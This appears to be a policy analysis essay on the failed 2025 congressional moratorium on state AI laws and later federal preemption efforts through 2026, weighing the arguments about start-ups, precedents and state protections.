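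The dispute over Colorado's AI law continues. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the state's draft rules went beyond the new statute, for instance by requiring deployers to name every source of personal data. EPIC, the privacy group that had opposed the moratorium, joined other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the statute's start date.

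The repeal is good evidence that the first act required too much, or at least more than Colorado was prepared to enforce. It is weaker evidence for a moratorium, because the state narrowed its law without one, though federal pressure played a part. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state AI laws and in the EU's agreement that month to delay its own act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that legislators in other states were already turning from broad frameworks like Colorado's to narrower disclosure rules, which the moratorium would also have blocked states from enforcing.

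### Start-ups and the largest companies

Obernolte denied that the moratorium was a gift to the largest technology companies. He said they could cope with a thousand state laws, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Bhargava said that large companies have "buildings full of lawyers". He had founded a digital-assets company that struggled to compete with a larger rival because it lacked the staff to check each state's rules. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because reading a statute costs about the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand, so the small company pays more in proportion to its size.

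The moratorium's supporters had little evidence of how much more differing state laws would cost. Their one figure for the cost of an AI law was 330,000 euros, which Guthrie attributed to a study. It was an estimate for complying with one part of the EU Act, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an American state's law. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record, Evans asked for data on the cost of contradictory state laws. Heather cited the same figure, then conceded, "I don't know that there is good data out there" on complying with Colorado's law, since it was not yet in force. Thierer's written statement refers to an essay on what AI legislation might cost but gives no amount. Seventeen months later, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on the Chamber's behalf that Colorado had published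 no quantitative analysis of compliance costs.

Kak thought the supporters had misidentified what holds start-ups back. She said a few firms own the enormous resources needed to build ever larger AI systems. Those firms "play kingmaker" because they control both what smaller companies need to build a product and how those companies reach customers. Bhargava, however, said that few people had heard of OpenAI before November 2022, and that it and Anthropic, in which his firm has invested, had since become leaders. Kak thought most such challengers depend on the largest companies to survive. Neither offered figures at the hearing, and both could be right, since a start-up can grow very fast while relying on another company's computers.

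Kak's point doesn't answer the argument about legal costs, because a start-up that rents its computing from a large company still has to pay its lawyers. But it does suggest that the moratorium would have left a bigger obstacle for start-ups in place while relieving the large companies too. Her account of the lobbying in Colorado also suggests that state rules do trouble large companies, which may oppose a rule even when they can easily afford to follow it.

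Kak also pointed out that many small businesses buy AI rather than build it, and said they were exposed to "snake-oil salesmen" whose claims they could not check. A dentist who buys software to screen job applicants benefits from a law that makes the developer disclose its limitations. The same law may also require the dentist to send notices and arrange human reviews, as Colorado's new act does, with no exemption for small deployers. California's rules, however, exempt businesses that fall below all three of its thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. An exemption like this protects small start-ups while keeping the rules for large companies, whereas the moratorium made no distinction by company size.

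### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent

Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which banned multiple and discriminatory internet taxes. He argued that Congress had let the internet grow by keeping such burdens off it, and that a moratorium would do the same for AI.

The resemblance is closest on discrimination. A state could not tax a purchase more heavily because the customer made it online, but it could apply an ordinary tax to online and offline purchases alike. The AI moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws follows the same principle.

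The principle works better for taxes than for safety rules. A book ordered online costs a state no more in public services than one bought in a store, so there is seldom a good reason to tax it more. But a state may have good reason to set different rules for chatbots than for books, or for software that scores thousands of tenants than for one landlord's judgment. A state that gives up a tax can also raise the money elsewhere, but one that gives up a safety rule has no substitute unless a general law prevents the same harm.

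Thierer's written statement added a second example, a 2004 act that restricted regulation of the new commercial human spaceflight industry. This is a closer parallel to the AI moratorium because it concerned regulation rather than tax. But people who board a rocket know they are taking a risk, while someone turned down for a flat may not know that an algorithm was involved.

The 1998 act is also a poor precedent for a short moratorium, because Congress made it permanent in 2016, eighteen years after passing it. Permanence may have done little harm in a ban on discriminatory taxes, but it does not fit well with Obernolte's hope that the AI moratorium would last only months.

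## How the moratorium passed the House, fell in the Senate and returned

The House passed the budget bill, which included the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214 early on 22 May 2025, the morning after Kak testified. According to the Washington Examiner's *House passes landmark ‘one big, beautiful bill’ to deliver Trump's tax cuts* (2025), no Democrat supported the bill, two Republicans voted against it and a third voted present, citing the deficit. Members were voting on a $4 trillion package, so the result is poor evidence of what they thought about AI.

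Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then came out against it because of the moratorium. If she had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition only really picked up after the House had voted. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told the newsletter that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her state had just passed, and that legislators would have no chance to respond for two years.

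### Tying the moratorium to broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd rule, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed. On 5 June the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that made the ban a condition of federal funding. It would withhold broadband and AI infrastructure funds for ten years from states that wanted to regulate AI, according to Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban* (2025). On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that Cruz's provision complied with the Byrd rule and could stay in the bill, CFO Dive reported.

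The House version applied to every state, while the Senate version let a state keep enforcing its AI laws if it went without the money.

Senators disagreed about how much money that was. The Sun Malaysia reported that an earlier version would have barred states that regulated AI from the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, known as BEAD, which pays for internet connections in rural areas. On 25 June Cruz released new text that he said restricted only states drawing on a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it still held the whole programme hostage. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* suggests that each could have had a point, because a state that accepted any of the new money risked losing its entire share of the existing BEAD money.

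On Cruz's reading, the Senate version was a much weaker moratorium. The new fund was little more than 1% the size of BEAD, and a state with many AI laws, such as California, could have turned down its share. The condition would then have applied mainly to states that had few AI laws to give up. Cantwell did not think states could refuse so freely, because the Commerce Department ran the programme and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported the moratorium.

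Kak criticised the Senate version in an interview for *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025). She said its supporters were looking for a way to get "a sweeping rollback on state legislation" past the Byrd rule, since on its face the proposal "would never survive". This is a fair description of what Cruz was doing. But the parliamentarian accepted his version ten days later, so opponents could no longer rely on Senate procedure to block it and had to win the vote.

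She was less careful about start-ups, calling the argument that state laws hurt them a "smokescreen" despite their legal costs.

### Who opposed it

State officials were the most important opponents. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. The governors wrote to John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, on 27 June. PYMNTS quotes their complaint that the moratorium "threatens to undo all the work states have done" against the misuse of AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary to President Trump in his first term, led the governors' effort.

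The Republican governors mattered because striking the provision took a simple majority. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they would need only four Republicans to join them.

Outside government, opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement, and trade unions, civil liberties groups and songwriters issued their own. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. One was Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit Kak had discussed. PBS quotes her as saying that the moratorium gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

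The AI industry was divided. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent a letter of support on behalf of hundreds of businesses, and OpenAI lobbied for a ban on state laws. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times on 5 June that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He asked for a federal law requiring leading AI companies to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results.

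Some conservatives also rejected the patchwork argument. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules.

### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium for weeks and joined Cantwell on 18 June at an online meeting with the attorneys general of both their states. She particularly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission.

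On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a performer's voice or likeness. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a copy of the Senate's record, shows that they filed it that day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

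The agreement lasted about a day. Late that night the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, published an analysis of the wording. The amendment listed the kinds of law that states could still enforce, ending with the common law, followed by a comma and the condition that the law not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The institute argued that the comma made the condition apply to the whole list. In that case, the ELVIS Act would probably have lost its protection, because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

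The same problem would have affected many other laws. The coalition of over 130 groups pointed out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* that a rule written for a danger AI creates will usually burden AI more than anything else. In the committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, because even long-standing common law could have become unenforceable against AI companies if it burdened them too much. The House text was at least meant to leave such law alone. Under the compromise, a company facing a negligence suit like Garcia's could have argued that liability was itself an undue burden. The plaintiff would have had to contest that argument,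 even though a court might well have rejected it.

On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent the institute's analysis to Senate leaders, and Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Davis told AP he had also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Late that evening, Blackburn abandoned the compromise. She called its language "unacceptable" because it did less than the Kids Online Safety Act to let states protect children, according to News From The States. She then joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision.

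The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, during a night of votes on amendments to the budget bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records this as vote 363. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the provision, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to strike his own provision.

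The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. Inside Privacy reports that the House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act became law without any moratorium.

The 99 to 1 vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because the provision's author had already given up. Cruz says in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had an obvious reason to say so, but his claim is hard to rule out because senators never voted on the compromise.

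### Why the moratorium failed

Sen. Marsha Blackburn gave two reasons. On the Senate floor she spoke of "problems with the language". In a statement her office released that day, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she argued that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. Her objection to the language explains why the compromise collapsed when it did, while her insistence on federal protections explains why the wording mattered so much to her.

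Thierer, the R Street Institute witness, had first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024 and wanted this one to pass. He told AP that Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" had been "the differentiating factor". Conservatives who believed that social media companies had suppressed their views during the pandemic did not want to give the same industry ten years without state AI rules. Many also objected to taking power from the states. Supporters replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce.

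Cruz blamed outsiders, including China and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Outsiders may have played a part, but he left out the Republican governors, whom he most needed to persuade.

The Byrd rule probably contributed to the moratorium's defeat indirectly. The parliamentarian had approved the provision, but complying with the rule had meant tying it to broadband grants, and Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to putting those grants at risk. Others thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

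*Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives much of the credit to campaign groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and to the Institute for Law and AI. But it calls the result a victory more for opponents of the technology industry than for people worried about extreme risks from AI. Its author bets that a narrower moratorium, covering only state laws on those extreme risks, would have passed. That is a plausible guess, because Blackburn had been ready to accept the moratorium once she thought children and musicians would still be protected.

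The AP and Transformer analyses and Blackburn's statement do not mention Kak or her testimony. Blackburn's argument that federal protections should come first was close to Kak's. But governors, attorneys general and House Democrats were making similar arguments, so the resemblance is not evidence that the testimony influenced Blackburn.

### AI Now's warning about a weak federal law

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, published three weeks before the Senate vote, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) looked at what might come after the moratorium. They warned that a weak federal law could do as much harm as no regulation if it required some basic disclosures from AI companies and then barred states from asking for more. They agreed with Amodei that companies should disclose more, but his proposal worried them because they thought a law focused on transparency could undercut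 stronger state rules.

Their main evidence was the industry's record. In 2019, as calls to ban police use of facial recognition grew, several companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits instead of a ban. They also noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress that regulation was "essential", and that within fifteen months his company was lobbying against a safety provision in a California bill. These cases show that a company's support for regulation may not extend to strict rules, but not that a disclosure law would be useless.

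The warning also made AI Now's position harder to defend in a coalition. The moratorium clearly set no federal rules, but people will disagree about whether a particular federal standard is too weak to justify displacing state law. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation". Paxton wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the states free to handle the rest. Kak wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

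"It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Kak said in remarks that the AI Now Institute published after the moratorium fight. "The harder question is: What is it that we do want?"

### Preemption without Congress

The week of the vote, Guthrie said he would look for another route to preemption. In November 2025, according to an opinion piece in UnHerd (2025), the Trump administration and technology lobbyists tried to put the moratorium into the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

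On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main instructions. The attorney general was to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws were to lose access to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. The second instruction revived a version of the funding condition that senators had removed in July.

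The order has legal force inside the federal government, but it does not itself cancel any state law. The task force can win only by persuading a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The funding condition can still put pressure on states without a court ruling, because a poor state may decide that keeping a disputed AI law is not worth losing the money.

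The lawsuits against Colorado's AI Act set no precedent on preemption because the state replaced the act before a court decided whether it was lawful.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a court finds a state law incompatible with federal law even though Congress did not expressly override it. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law. A final statement would tell companies how the commission interprets the law, but judges could disagree. The commission's leaders were proposing to use against a state's AI rules the same body of law behind the enforcement work Kak had cited at the 2025 hearing.

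### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework of non-binding recommendations for legislation, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

The most serious bill came from Obernolte and Trahan, who had taken opposite sides at the 2025 hearing. In June 2026 they released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

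Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties on companies developing the most advanced AI models. They would have to publish model cards, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for companies and people that use AI, and rules on what state agencies buy.

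The bill as introduced would therefore have allowed most of the state action needed to address Kak's examples. States could still have restricted companion chatbots for children, or required agencies to test software before using it to cut home care or accuse people of fraud. The bill's narrower scope is also close to that of the moratorium that Transformer's author had guessed could pass. The bill comes closest to what AI Now warned about in its treatment of the largest developers, because states could not have added to the federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents.

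Trahan has since proposed to change that. In a summary of 19 November 2026 she called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones. Kak had wanted the same arrangement for privacy. Floor preemption would be harder to apply than it sounds. If the federal law required a full audit every two years and a state required a shorter one every year, someone would have to decide which gave more protection, and companies might still have to prepare for both.

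By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed in August for a September committee markup and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

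Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.
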